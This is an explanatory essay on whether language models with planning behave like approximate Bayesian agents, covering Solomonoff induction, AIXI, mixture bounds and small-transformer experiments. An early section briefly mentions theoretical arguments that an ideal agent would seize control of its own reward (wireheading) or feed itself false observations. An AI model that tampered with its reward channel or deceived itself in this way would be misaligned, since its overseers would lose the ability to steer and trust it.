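# Do language models combined with planning behave like approximate Bayesian agents?

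## What is a Bayesian agent, and why compare a language model with one?

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker with two parts. The first makes predictions by assigning probabilities to several hypotheses about the world and revising those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The second uses these predictions to work out what each available action would probably lead to, then takes the action with the best expected result. Philosophers and statisticians have long used this ideal as a standard of rational belief and choice, and some AI theorists use it to define what a perfectly intelligent machine would do.

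A language model is a neural network that outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Language models were not designed as Bayesian agents, but they do the same kind of job as the part of a Bayesian agent that makes predictions, and developers now routinely add something that resembles the part that chooses actions. If the resemblance is real, theorems about ideal agents are relevant to systems that people use every day. Some of these results are worrying, such as the arguments that an ideal agent would take control of its own reward (wireheading) or feed itself false observations (the delusion box). Such worries would need other support if the resemblance is superficial.

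### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, and an agent has no idea which. The agent starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. These probabilities are its prior. The coin then lands heads once. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each prior probability by the probability of heads under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The rescaled probabilities are its posterior.

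| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability it gave to heads | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin favours heads | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coin favours tails | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

To predict the next flip, the agent averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It uses both hypotheses, not just the likelier one. A predictor that works this way is a Bayesian mixture.

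Now someone offers a ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the next flip is heads. Expected utility is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. If we measure value in money, buying the ticket has an expected gain of 0.68 − 0.6 = 0.08. Declining gains nothing, so the agent buys. Before the first flip, buying the same ticket would have had an expected loss of 0.1, so the agent would have declined.

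A mixture's forecasts can be worse than those of any hypothesis in it by only a limited amount. Forecasts are usually scored by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the coin lands heads twice, the mixture has given that pair a probability of 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, while the hypothesis that favours heads gave it 0.64, so the mixture's loss is 0.91 bits higher in base-2 logarithms. The difference can never exceed 1 bit, however many times the coin is flipped, because the mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* that, in general, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log *w*, where *w* is the hypothesis's prior weight. The bound holds for every sequence and needs no assumption about where the data came from.

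Bayes' rule cannot supply the prior. On what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, a rational agent's degrees of belief must be consistent with one another and change by conditioning on the evidence, but there is no further constraint on where they start. To learn anything, though, a predictor has to start by treating some possibilities as more likely than others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Suppose it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. A learner that began by treating all possible functions as equally likely would still give each of the 19 possible answers for 0 the same probability, even after any number of further examples with other inputs.

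### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a particular way of being lopsided: take every computer program as a hypothesis and give short programs more weight. Picture a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it a program written by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of length |*p*| bits turns up with probability 2 to the power −|*p*|. The prior probability of a string of data *x* is then the chance that the computer's output begins with *x*. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*,

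$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

where *U* is the computer and the sum runs over the programs whose output starts with *x*. A thousand zeros in a row get a high probability, since a very short loop prints them. A thousand bits of static get roughly 2 to the power −1000, because nearly the only way to print them is to quote them in full. Prediction works as it did with the coin: divide the probability of the data plus a further 1 by the probability of the data alone.

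Solomonoff induction uses this mixture to make predictions. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities when the data are drawn from any computable probability distribution. By the bound above, it never does worse than a given computable predictor by more than a constant.

No computer can run it. Computing the sum requires knowing which programs will eventually print *x*, and a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may be about to start or may loop for ever. Turing's halting problem rules out any general method for telling which. A cleverer design would not help, because no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963 with a diagonal argument, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding whichever bit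 it rates at 0.5 or less. Every step is ordinary computation, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 0.5 and therefore never converges on the sequence.

Approximation is possible in a weak sense. As more programs are run for longer, the estimated predictions converge on the right values, although we can never tell how close they are. Functions of this kind are called limit-computable. Sterkenburg doubts that this helps much, since anyone who needs a forecast must stop somewhere, and a computable rule for when to stop makes the whole procedure a computable predictor, which fails by the diagonal argument. Another option is to penalise slow programs as well. Under Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, as *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes it, all the data that take more than about *n* steps to compute together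 have a prior probability of 1/*n*. This makes the scheme computable, but it assumes that the world takes little computation to simulate.

Researchers also disagree about what "short" means, since a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two universal languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but for any particular piece of data that number can outweigh everything else. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the computer access to all the information the observer already has. They prove that another predictor can outpredict this version only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data. Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection, that the guarantees follow from giving every hypothesis some positive weight, and the proofs make no visible use of a preference for short programs. The claim that a language model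 approximates Solomonoff induction is therefore vague until somebody specifies the language and the background information.

### AIXI

Solomonoff induction only watches. Marcus Hutter's AIXI also acts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, obtained it by joining Solomonoff's predictor to sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well over many steps, and named uncomputability as its major drawback. The agent lives in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*, and this repeats until a final cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. With *e* for a percept, meaning an observation together with its reward, and 1:*m* for everything from cycle 1 to cycle *m*, the line amounts to this:

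$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big) \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-|p|}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- **The last sum** is the predictor. Each *p* is a program that might be the agent's environment, and |*p*| is its length. The sum collects the programs that would answer the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ with exactly this series of observations and rewards. A program that contradicts what has already happened drops out, and this is all the learning that AIXI does.
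- **The round bracket** is the total reward from now until the end.
- **The sums over *e*** average that total over everything the agent might perceive, so that likely futures count for more.
- **Each max** stands for a later decision, which the agent will take with the benefit of whatever it has seen by then.
- **The arg max** at the front returns the best action for now, where a plain max would return its value.

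This calculation is planning because it alternates between max and sum, and the coin example shows why the order matters. Before any flip, the ticket at 0.6 is a bad buy. Suppose the agent can first pay to watch one flip. Half the time it will see heads, buy the ticket and expect to gain 0.08. Half the time it will see tails and not buy. Watching the flip is therefore worth 0.04, and the agent should pay any fee below that. The agent needs no separate preference for exploration, because the calculation already includes the value of information. AIXI explores for the same reason and stops when there is nothing useful left to learn.

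AIXI is incomputable because its predictor is, and the way it chooses actions makes it harder still to compute. In 2012 Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, but three years later Leike and Hutter proved that they are not for an agent with an unlimited horizon, as Hutter first defined it. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and no finite amount of approximation can distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference. The other is that the original definition of value is conditional on the agent surviving forever. An agent avoids both problems and is limit-computable if it accepts an action within a small margin of the best and uses a recursive definition of value.

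Even that agent would need far too much computation to run in practice. With only two actions and two possible percepts per cycle, looking ahead 20 cycles means comparing about 1.1 trillion paths. But much smaller versions do run, including MC-AIXI-CTW, a program Hutter describes. It replaces the set of all programs with a Bayesian mixture borrowed from data compression, and it samples the tree of possible futures instead of searching all of it. It learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Combining a Bayesian mixture with search can therefore work at that scale, but this doesn't establish whether language models have developed something similar in a different way.

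### What a language model has, and what developers add

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of a document's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole document. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average log loss on an enormous body of text. This task has the same form as the coin-watcher's and Solomonoff's, since each requires a probability for the next symbol given all the earlier ones and is scored by log loss.

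A base model has no preference among outcomes. Given the opening moves of a chess game, it predicts the move that a player in such a record would probably make, which may be a blunder. Developers add a preference for good moves in two main ways. Planning compares possible courses of action by their predicted results, for instance by searching a tree of continuations and keeping the best. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts at tasks and changes its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

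In a search program, the predictions and the comparison of actions are separate, and anyone can inspect both. Reinforcement learning leaves a single network whose outputs are no longer forecasts of what some document would contain. The 2026 essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, though sympathetic to the comparison with AIXI, concedes that such training produces a way of behaving that doesn't expose any explicit planning.

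So the claim under test has two parts, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a language model predicts approximately as a Bayesian mixture does. The second is that the planner, whether an outside search or the product of reinforcement learning, chooses approximately the actions with the highest expected utility *according to those predictions*. Collecting a lot of reward isn't enough to establish the second part, because a system can do that through good habits that don't use predictions.

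### Who holds what

The boldest position belongs to AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation built around the study of AIXI. Its founders wrote in their launch announcement that they believe agents which keep learning by reinforcement over long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI as they become increasingly powerful". They add at once that the claim needs more rigour, and that they are unsure of both the route and the closeness of the convergence. Their list of open questions is a fair guide to the gaps in the theory:

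- how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve;
- how limits on computation and model size interact with the preference for simple hypotheses;
- how an ideal predictor should turn Solomonoff's prior, whose probabilities can sum to less than 1, into a proper probability distribution;
- whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's.

The organisation can justify studying AIXI without settling these questions. One of its founders takes only what the announcement calls the "modest stance" that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. That could be true even if no real system closely resembled AIXI.

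Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, are more guarded. They regard pretraining on internet-scale text as a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale, and they read AIXI as a recipe for adding explicit planning to the pretrained model. They leave open how far today's agent software follows that recipe, and how far reinforcement learning produces that kind of decision-making inside the network. Ebtekar and colleagues also roughly endorse this view of pretraining, on evidence they call preliminary.

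Other researchers accept that a language model approximates something like Solomonoff induction over internet text, with a penalty on slow programs. But they argue that prediction alone involves no experiment, search or decision, so a model's success at prediction is no evidence that it is an AIXI-like agent. Their favourite example is Go. A perfect predictor of the games that humans had recorded by 2014 would play like those humans. They argue that it would not find the moves needed to beat AlphaGo, the program that overtook the best professionals soon afterwards, because finding those moves takes active learning, which is a different process from prediction.

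Rejecting both halves combines two objections that different people have made. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) object to the predictor in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, arguing that minimising log loss fits the probabilities found in the training data and does not by itself build a mixture weighted by program length. They also ran a test based on the bound from the coin example. A mixture that gives a tenth of its prior weight to some simple code can never trail that code by more than 3.32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10. They used 26 language-model checkpoints, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, directly as next-digit predictors on number streams from a fixed class of programs, and compared them with a standard code that ignores complexity. After 24 digits, the best checkpoint was already 4.5 bits behind that code and the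 median checkpoint was 36.5 bits behind.

That is poor performance for a universal predictor, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. The losses of the three checkpoints closest to the bound levelled off at 7 to 13 bits over 256 digits, as a genuine mixture's would if it gave the simple code a weight between 1/128 and 1/8192. The other checkpoints' losses kept growing, which is harder to reconcile with a mixture. Zenil and colleagues also exempt the frontier systems Fable and Astra, which they say are no longer purely statistical language models.

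The objection to the planner comes from a comment on the AIXI Labs announcement. The commenter grants that one can define a series of reinforcement learners that converges to AIXI on paper, but sees little reason to expect systems built by the usual methods to do so. AIXI takes its reward as given and maximises it over its whole life. Developers instead use reward to bring out the behaviour they want. They deliver it over short episodes, through a channel that is fairly hard to tamper with, and drop schemes that stop producing that behaviour. If developers keep selecting schemes this way, the resulting systems need not resemble AIXI. The commenter allows that this arrangement may change, and AIXI Labs is betting on longer tasks and continual learning.

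### Three senses of "approximately Bayesian"

Part of this disagreement is verbal, because people mean different things when they call a predictor approximately Bayesian.

One meaning of "approximately Bayesian" is that a model's predictions are close to those of a given posterior. To test this, a researcher chooses the hypotheses and the prior, computes the correct prediction, and measures how close the model's prediction is. For the coin after one head, the correct prediction is 0.68. If a model answers 0.70, its average log loss is 0.0014 bits per flip higher than if it had answered correctly. This difference is called the KL divergence. The test is exact, but it requires a known prior, and nobody knows the right prior for internet text.

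A model is internally coherent if its probabilities fit together as those of a Bayesian agent with some prior would, so testing for coherence doesn't require choosing a particular prior. Before any flip, the agent in the example puts 0.5 on the coin that favours heads. It expects to move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance after one flip, and the average of those is again 0.5. A predictor that expected its probability to rise on average would be incoherent. A coherent agent can still be badly wrong. If the coin favours heads, an agent that began 99 per cent sure it favours tails would, without any error in its reasoning, give the next head a probability of only about 0.22 after seeing one head.

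The most demanding sense concerns mechanism. Something inside the model must represent the hypotheses, or an adequate summary of them, and update that representation as evidence arrives. For the coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails is an adequate summary because it determines the posterior. A program that stores this number and converts it into a probability is therefore doing Bayesian inference in compressed form. A lookup table with an entry for every sequence of up to ten flips would give the same answers without updating anything, but unlike the program, it would have no answer after the eleventh flip. Their predictions over the first ten flips would be identical, so a researcher would have to look inside to tell them apart.

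## Why might training to predict text produce a Bayesian predictor?

Language models are trained by adjusting a network to reduce log loss, with no explicit use of Bayes' rule, a prior or a list of hypotheses. The argument that this training should still produce a Bayesian mixture combines a few lines of correct algebra with several assumptions, most of which fail for real text.

### Log loss and the mixture

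Suppose we pick one of the two coins from the earlier example at random, flip it twice, record the pair of results, and repeat this millions of times. We then train a network to lower its average log loss on these pairs, without including which coin produced each one.

Two heads turn up with probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34, and so do two tails. Each of the mixed pairs has probability 0.16. These are the mixture's own probabilities, so picking a coin and flipping it amounts to drawing a pair from the mixture. The same holds for any collection of tasks. If task *ν* has prior probability *w*<sub>ν</sub> and produces the sequence *x* with probability *ν*(*x*), the training data follow the mixture

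$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

Now let *ρ*(*x*) be the probability that the network gives to *x*. Its average log loss is the average of −log *ρ*(*x*) over sequences from *ξ*. Adding and subtracting log *ξ*(*x*) splits this in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log\rho(x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log\xi(x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of the mixture}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\Big[\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\Big]}_{\text{KL divergence from } \xi \text{ to } \rho}$$

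The entropy measures how unpredictable the data are, and training doesn't change it. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when *ρ* and *ξ* agree on every sequence that can occur. So the loss is lowest when the network equals the Bayesian mixture. The probability this network gives the next symbol is the mixture's probability of the sequence including that symbol, divided by its probability of the sequence so far. This equals the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

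For the coins, the entropy is 1.904 bits per pair of flips. A network that always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 2 bits. A network that assumed it had the likelier coin after the first flip, and so gave heads a probability of 0.8 after a head, would have a loss of 1.962 bits. Only the Bayesian answer, 0.68 after a head, lowers the loss to the entropy.

The network's parameters stop changing when training ends, but its prediction still moves from 0.5 to 0.68 when it sees a head, so anything it learns about a new coin comes from the context. An early paper by Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma (2021) applied this idea to in-context learning in language models. According to the summary of that line of work in *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), a model pretrained on long coherent documents can pick up a task from a few examples by inferring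 the hidden concept they share.

### What the proof assumes

The network must have enough capacity to represent the mixture, and the optimiser must find parameters that represent it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this pair of assumptions unrealistic. Nobody knows the entropy of text, so it is hard to say how far real training falls short. If a model's loss were 2 bits per token, the unavoidable part might be 1.9 bits or 1.2.

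Real training sets are also finite. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives a small example of the trouble this causes. Suppose a coin is fair and a network can express only two answers, "always tails" and "heads a quarter of the time". If all *m* training flips land tails, which has probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, training selects "always tails", and the first head then incurs an infinite log loss. The average loss over possible training sets is therefore infinite, however large *m* is. Li and Teng prove that if the harm from limited data is measured by squared error instead, it shrinks exponentially as training sequences accumulate. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. If every string of 100 bits is possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2<sup>−100</sup>, so the guarantee is uninformative until there are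 around 2<sup>200</sup> training sequences. Networks may well learn much faster, but this proof does not show that they do.

The proof also takes the test tasks from the training prior, and people don't write prompts by sampling internet documents.

The argument also assumes that the text was generated by drawing tasks from a fixed list. Internet text was not produced this way, and any distribution over documents can be written as a mixture of tasks in countless ways. At one extreme, every document is its own task. Conditioning then means discarding the documents that don't match the text so far, and the Bayesian predictor is a lookup table that cannot predict what follows a new sentence. The algebra holds equally well when the hypotheses are languages, authors, topics and rules. Only this second kind of mixture would make the result interesting, and log loss alone cannot select it.

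### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by choosing the tasks themselves. If each task is a random program run on a universal computer, the mixture is Solomonoff's, apart from limits on running time and length. A model that perfectly minimised prediction loss would then be a computable version of Solomonoff induction.

They generated random programs in a simple language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the team skewed the sampling towards programs with interesting output, which raised the yield 137-fold. They also proved that, under mild conditions, such skewing leaves the mixture universal. They then trained several kinds of network on about 64 million of these outputs, including Transformers, the architecture behind today's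 language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a running memory.

Since nobody can compute the ideal predictor, the team compared the networks with a rough ceiling on its loss, based on the length of a tidied version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks came in under this ceiling without seeing the programs. Larger networks did better, and every network found the output of longer programs harder. All this fits the theory, although the authors call the ceiling loose, so a network can beat it and still be far from ideal. (On a simpler source whose ideal predictor is computable, the largest Transformers matched it.)

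The transfer results were weaker. The team tested the program-trained Transformers on fifteen tasks outside the training data, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and found them slightly more accurate than a predictor that treats all symbols as equally likely. LSTMs transferred best to a different family of sequences, in which each symbol depends on a few recent ones. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers predicted poorly. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that this happened because these Transformers used fixed codes to mark each symbol's position and had never seen a code for any position beyond 256. If so, the failure is weak evidence about Transformers in general. But an ideal predictor would not have had this problem, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that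 their networks have Solomonoff's universality.

### What an approximate minimiser keeps

A trained network never reaches the minimum, so the useful question is how much of the Bayesian guarantee survives when it gets close. Li and Teng answered this in October 2026. They measure a predictor's error on a task by taking the squared difference between its probability and the true one for each possible next symbol, then adding these up over the whole sequence. For the exact mixture, the total stays within about log(1/*w*) on a task of prior weight *w*, even if the sequence never ends. Suppose instead that the network's overall log loss exceeds the minimum by up to *η* bits per sequence. Its error on that task, *S*, then obeys

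$$S \le 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. The log term grows slowly as tasks get rarer, whereas the other term doubles every time *w* halves. With *η* = 0.1:

| Prior weight *w* | log₂(1/*w*) | *η*/*w* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2<sup>−1</sup> | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2<sup>−5</sup> | 5 | 3.2 |
| 2<sup>−10</sup> | 10 | 102 |
| 2<sup>−20</sup> | 20 | about 105,000 |

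The approximation barely raises the error bound for common tasks, but for a task with a weight of about one in a million, it raises the bound from about 20 to about 115,000. No predictor's error can exceed 2,000 over 1,000 symbols, so the bound is uninformative at that length.

A better proof would not remove the *η*/*w* term, because Li and Teng construct a predictor whose error is of that order. Suppose a task always prints the same sequence, with an opening so distinctive that the mixture gives it a probability of only about *w*. The predictor copies the mixture except after this opening, where it predicts 50/50 for the next *N* symbols. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of log loss, and only in the fraction *w* of cases where the opening appears. The overall loss therefore rises by at most *wN* bits, so *N* can be as large as *η*/*w*. With *η* = 0.1 and *w* = 2<sup>−20</sup>,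 the predictor can predict 50/50 for 104,857 symbols in a row on a completely predictable sequence and still be within 0.1 bits of the best possible loss. Each of those predictions adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of about 52,400. For Solomonoff's mixture, there are infinitely many tasks on which an approximation can fail like this.

Li and Teng prove that the extra error, averaged over tasks in proportion to their prior weights, is at most 0.69*η*, or 0.07 here. The bad predictor satisfies this bound because its average is 52,400 multiplied by one in a million, or about 0.05. A benchmark that samples tasks in roughly the same proportions as the training data would therefore not detect the failure.

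An *η* of 0.1 is tiny because it covers the whole sequence. A model that loses an extra 0.001 bits per token reaches that total in 100 tokens. Real gaps are probably much larger, which makes the guarantee for rare tasks even weaker. However, the bad predictor was constructed deliberately, and nothing in the proof implies that ordinary training produces anything like it. There is some evidence that milder versions occur. Li and Teng cite earlier work on distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) in which average performance improved while performance on rare groups got worse.

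The theory also suggests that developers can protect a rare family of tasks by adding examples of it, because the protection depends on the whole family's share of the training data. If they raise that share to 1 per cent, *η*/*w* falls to 10. The same mathematics implies that the choice of programming language matters more for an approximate predictor than for an exact one. If translating between two languages takes 10 bits, an exact Solomonoff predictor built on the wrong one loses about 10 bits. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's bound on the average error contains *η* multiplied by 4<sup>10</sup>, which is again about 105,000.

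### The No Free Lunch argument

These results leave open how a network predicts sequences unlike any in its training data. Training scores the network only on its training examples, and many predictors whose predictions match on those examples differ on other sequences.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that no appeal to data can settle which of these predictors to trust. In the earlier example, where an unknown function returned 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, about 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, spread evenly over the 19 possible answers for 0. Both *f*(*x*) = *x* and *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 (taking the remainder after division by 19) fit, but the first returns 0 for 0 and the second returns 9. The textbook advice is to choose from a small set of functions, so that a good fit is unlikely to be luck. The 361 straight lines form such a set, but so do the 361 cubics that begin *x*³ − 4*x*²,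 which include the second function. The advice doesn't identify which small set contains the true function.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple rules doesn't resolve the difficulty, because learning from past problems is itself a learning problem, to which the same count applies. They imagine a population of creatures, each hard-wired with some function. Only those that answer correctly for the inputs 4, 8 and 11 on the first three days survive. If the original population held every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on day four. A useful bias must therefore be present from the start, and they propose their version of Solomonoff's preference for short programs.

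The negative half of this argument is a counting argument, and it is correct. It also applies to the random-program experiments. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, fitting the outputs of random programs does not constrain a network's behaviour on new inputs at all, so any generalisation must be partly due to the architecture and the training method.

The positive half is weaker. A learner needs a bias that suits its world, and many biases narrower than a preference for short programs might suit human text. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a guarantee for their bias, which is a good reason to want a predictor to have it but is not evidence that a given network does. As evidence, they cite a proof by Buzaglo and others that wide networks with random parameters disproportionately compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Narrow networks resemble small circuits, which are related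 to short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether this result extends to favouring all short programs and how ordinary training affects the bias.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and next-token prediction approximates his induction. The proof begins with arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor by using about −log₂ *p* bits to encode a symbol to which the predictor gave probability *p*. Wan and Mei package the compressed form of a text *x* with a step count and a random seed, and treat the package as a program that prints *x*. The sum of 2^(−package length) over all seeds is *M̄*(*x*), which cannot exceed Solomonoff's *M*(*x*) because these packages are only some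 of the programs that print *x*. Lower training loss means shorter packages, so *M̄* rises towards *M*. The next-token probabilities derived from *M̄* are the language model's own, up to a factor that cancels.

But the same steps work for any predictor. Applied to a table of letter frequencies, they would also yield an *M̄* below *M* whose predictions match the table's. The size of the model makes no difference either, because Wan and Mei build its parameters into the universal computer, where they add nothing to the length of a program. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that *M̄* is close to *M*. Zenil and colleagues object that a lower bound can rise without getting close to what it bounds. They add that Wan and Mei's later version states the closeness as an assumption.

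Zenil and colleagues think language models are lossy statistical compressors that capture the regularities in their data well enough to predict typical text, but don't recover the programs that generated it. Their main argument, that log loss rewards a model only for matching the training distribution, uses the same algebra as the argument for the Bayesian mixture. Training with more computing power on the same loss only makes the match closer. If developers filter or reweight the data, they change the distribution the model matches, and Zenil and colleagues would credit the resulting skill to the filtering.

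That is correct, and it refutes the idea that log loss alone yields Solomonoff induction. It doesn't rule out a model reaching Solomonoff induction through its data or architecture, as Zenil and colleagues accept. When the data are outputs of random programs, copying the training distribution is the same as approximating a program-weighted mixture.

Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. In one, predictors were given 16 bits from each of 48 short programs and had to predict the next 64. A small Transformer got 54 per cent of the bits right, hardly better than guessing. A mixture over all the candidate programs that fitted the 16 bits, weighted towards shorter ones, got 65 per cent. But the Transformer was trained only on those 16 bits, not on a range of tasks, so the log-loss derivation gives no reason to expect Bayesian behaviour from it. A mixture that weighted every fitting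 program equally got 75 per cent, so having the right list of candidates clearly helped in this test, but preferring short programs did not.

They also tested whether the 26 language-model checkpoints from their earlier test, given no chance to reason, behave like any mixture over a fixed class of 177,591 simple programs. In 80 of 91 runs they did not, because they gave some probability to continuations that no program in the class would produce. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that any model not confined to the class must do this. Solomonoff's own mixture would also fail the test, because it includes every program outside the class too. The checkpoints' losses compared with a simple code are better evidence, although the three models that came closest to a mixture's guarantee also put the most probability on tokens other than digits. The test discards that probability, which reached 83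 per cent for the most affected checkpoint in the panel.

In one of their side results, an established Bayesian compression method run on the same 16-bit task had a far lower log loss than the Transformer (0.8 against 6.9) but still got only 54 per cent of the later bits right. A method can therefore compress well without capturing the rule that generated the data, so language models' success as compressors is weak evidence that they approximate Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues suggest a sharper test, which is to find sequences that are equally regular by a statistical compressor's measure but come from programs of very different lengths, and see whether a model's predictions follow the programs. They have not yet reported results from this test.

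Young and Witbrock suggest that a Transformer might approximate a Bayesian mixture over machines simpler than general computers, such as finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. Such an automaton can track whether it has seen an even number of ones, but it cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Young and Witbrock cite experiments by Delétang and others in which Transformers generalised well on tasks that need only such machines and worse on tasks that need more memory. This hypothesis is more modest than either slogan and fits the findings better. It would explain why Grau-Moya's Transformers did so well on sequences governed by a few recent symbols and transferred so little from random programs.

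It applies most naturally to a model that answers without reasoning first. A model that is allowed to reason can write down intermediate results and read them back, which gives it extra steps and something like the external memory that an automaton lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues cite several theoretical results on this and regard reasoning as a move towards universal computation. So the class of hypotheses that a language model can mix over may depend on whether it is allowed to reason. The experiments described here tested only models that were not allowed to reason.

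## Do small transformers compute the correct posterior when it is known?

Researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian prediction for data from processes much simpler than random programs, and compare it with the prediction of a small Transformer trained from scratch. The networks often come within about a hundredth of a bit of the exact prediction. But they fail at some tasks that are easy for a Bayesian, and when the training data reuse a limited set of tasks, a network can behave as if it had a different prior from the one that generated its data. None of these networks reasons before answering, and the largest has 316 million parameters.

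### Matching the exact prediction

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested the two-coin example on real networks. They trained one two-layer Transformer on coins with a bias of 0.8 or 0.2, and another on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Each followed its matching Bayesian mixture at every length tested. On new sequences of 256 flips from the first kind of coin, a Bayesian who knows that only two biases are possible needs 2.290 fewer bits than one who thinks any bias is possible. The first network needed 2.293 fewer bits than the second.

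*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested transformers on a problem with more unknowns than a coin's single bias. Each training sequence came from a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves and revealed it one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> such mappings, too many for a network to memorise. The correct forecast is simple, because every output that has not yet appeared is equally likely. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain, so the forecast should have an entropy of 3 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters missed the correct entropy by 0.003 bits on average, and the KL divergence between its forecasts and the correct ones was about 0.001 bits. It did not have to represent every mapping, because the list of used outputs is enough to determine the correct forecast.

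Updating is harder when the hidden fact changes over time. Suppose that after every flip, someone swaps the coin for the other one with probability 0.1. After one head, the probability that the coin just flipped favours heads is 0.8, as before, but the probability that the next coin favours heads is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second head raises the latter probability to 0.84, and it never passes 0.88, however long the run of heads. This kind of source is called a hidden Markov process, in which an unseen state changes at random and determines the chances of each visible symbol.

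Agarwal and colleagues trained a Transformer on processes with five hidden states, starting each sequence with a header that gave the process's probabilities. The entropy of its output was off by 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length used in training, and by 0.029 bits over 50. But the header left only the current state to infer, and another Transformer of nearly the same size, trained for a comparison between architectures, was off by 0.049 bits even at the training length. Agarwal and colleagues also describe the training target in two ways, once as the next symbol and once as the posterior over hidden states. If the second is right, they trained the network on the posterior directly, and the result doesn't show that learning to predict symbols produces it.

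The comparison does show that architecture matters. An LSTM was within 0.009 bits on the mapping task but off by 0.41 bits on the hidden Markov task, about as bad as a plain feed-forward network.

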